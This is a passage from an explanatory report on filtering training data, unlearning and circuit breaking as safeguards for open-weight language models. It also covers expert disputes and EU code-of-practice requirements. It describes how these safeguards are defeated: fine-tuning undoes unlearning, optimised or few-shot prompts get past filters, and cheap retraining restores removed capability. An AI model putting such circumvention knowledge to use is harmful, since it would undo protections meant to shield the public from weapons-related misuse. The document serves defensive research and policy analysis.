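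Anthropic's objection to filtering is similar. It calls filtering "a blunt instrument", and with GRAM it is attempting something more flexible. In the same article, the company says that controlling what a model knows would protect against misuse more robustly than refusals and classifiers. It evidently sees the appeal that Wei described, but doubts that filtering is the way to achieve that control.

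### Open-weight models

After an open release, the person running the model decides which safeguards to keep. A classifier is a separate program, so they can leave it out. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that such programs remain useful to people who deploy a model responsibly but can't prevent anyone from changing its weights. But refusal training, unlearning and circuit breaking are built into the weights, so removing them takes work, though usually very little.

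Tests on the model as released can make these methods look better than they are. *DETER* measured its largest models' loss on correct answers to medical questions, which is higher when a model assigns those answers a lower probability. Compared with an unfiltered model, filtering alone raised this loss by 1.27, filtering with active suppression during pretraining raised it by 4.09, and filtering followed by RMU raised it by 4.69. RMU had the largest effect at first, but fine-tuning on medical articles undid it far sooner than it undid the suppression. RMU also did more harm to biology, the neighbouring subject that the researchers wanted to keep, raising the loss on biology questions by 1.13, compared with 0.59 for suppression.

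*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that attempts to make unlearning resist tampering may keep failing because researchers have trained models against too narrow a range of attacks, or because methods applied after pretraining can't change a model deeply enough to remove some kinds of knowledge. The paper proposes running such methods for much longer, or during pretraining. The suppression in *DETER* tests that idea, and the results so far are promising, though the amounts of text are still tiny. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in models with 113 million parameters to 20 times in the largest, while RMU's stayed at about 1.3 to 1.5 times.

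Filtering has the best record of resisting further training in language models. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that removing information from a model does not guarantee slow relearning, and that the slower relearning of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models may have had little to do with the missing information. Their experiments on those models used fewer than 300 training steps, against 10,000 in the original study, so they bear more on how quickly the filtered models recover than on how much they eventually recover. Still, a developer can't assume that a filter will resist an untested method. In protein models, ordinary retraining restored the lost performance for less than $100.

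### Combining filtering with circuit breaking

Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to use both. When O'Brien and colleagues compared them before any tampering, neither was clearly better. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, while filtering gave slightly lower scores when the researchers scored each answer separately. Circuit breaking was weaker than filtering against prompts that a program had optimised to draw out answers, but stronger against prompts that began with 16 solved examples.

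Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the solved examples well. They also did better than models with filtering alone when the researchers interfered directly with a model's internal activity as it answered. Against further training on the subject, circuit breaking added little, if any, protection beyond that of the filter.

Circuit breaking's most useful addition to filtering is protection against material supplied in the prompt, which is filtering's main gap. Fine-tuning the model, even on unrelated text, would probably remove this protection and leave only the filter working. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together with others, withstood every combined attack.

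### O'Brien's reassessment

The first public descriptions of *Deep Ignorance* were optimistic. The University of Oxford quoted Stephen Casper, who led the study with O'Brien, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. This overstates the results, because further training raised the filtered models' scores.

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, since attackers can train them on the missing subject or put the material in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He thought strict filtering might work for a while but would fail as models became more capable. A robust solution, in his view, would keep a model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it from material in the prompt, and nobody yet knows how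 to do this. He urged developers of open models to invest in research on the problem immediately.

O'Brien also thought that the 2025 paper he had worked on was too optimistic. It had reported the same weaknesses, so he mostly regretted the emphasis. It was written to show what filtering could do, and he now thought it should have started from how an attacker would defeat filtering. He withdrew one argument, a footnote suggesting that a model with a search tool adds little because its user could search too. He said he had been judging by the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, he was getting an enormous amount of help from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock, even though he could write code himself.

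Several people disagreed with him, though none argued that filtering was sufficient by itself. One had seen developers of open models say very little about filtering, and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. That is a fair question about language models, but developers of biological models have cited filtering as a reason for releasing weights. Another participant had instead become more optimistic about filtering, but did not explain why.

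A third critic argued that the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release open models much weaker than their hosted models of the same name. O'Brien replied that Kimi K3.1 Pro was too capable to dismiss. He thought news coverage had emphasized the filtering even though its measured effect on hacking was weak. The critic doubted that the weights Moonshot AI was about to release would match the model it had demonstrated. The company has since released the weights, but the disagreement remains open without an outside test of the model's hacking ability.

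### What official guidance asks for

Independent experts wrote the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that following the code is an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the people who led the drafting expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies.

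The code mentions data filtering but does not require it. Measure 5.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists eight examples of safety measures, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data". Others include screening prompts and answers, training the model to refuse, and initially limiting access to vetted users. Developers can choose among them, but the measures they choose must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model.

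The code's only example of what to filter is data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Omitting knowledge of weapons here is slightly odd, because experiments have found filtering more effective against specialised knowledge than against general tendencies, but the drafters may have meant to illustrate a less familiar use. Elsewhere the code encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value to medicine, as a precise filter is meant to do.

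The condition about release matters more than the list. Refusal training might be robust enough for a hosted model with classifiers around it, but it could hardly meet the condition in an open-weight model, where a small amount of fine-tuning removes it. The case for filtering is stronger, but the code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must survive. A developer could cite the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that filtered models resisted in *Deep Ignorance*, to which a regulator could reply with O'Brien's later view that filtering alone is not enough.

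Developers that follow the code must describe every safety measure and its limitations in a report to the EU's AI Office. This could give regulators the details about filtering that are missing from the public summaries of training data. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

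The Commission can ask developers for information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would work well for a hosted model, because the company can stop serving it, but recalling an open-weight model could only end its official distribution.
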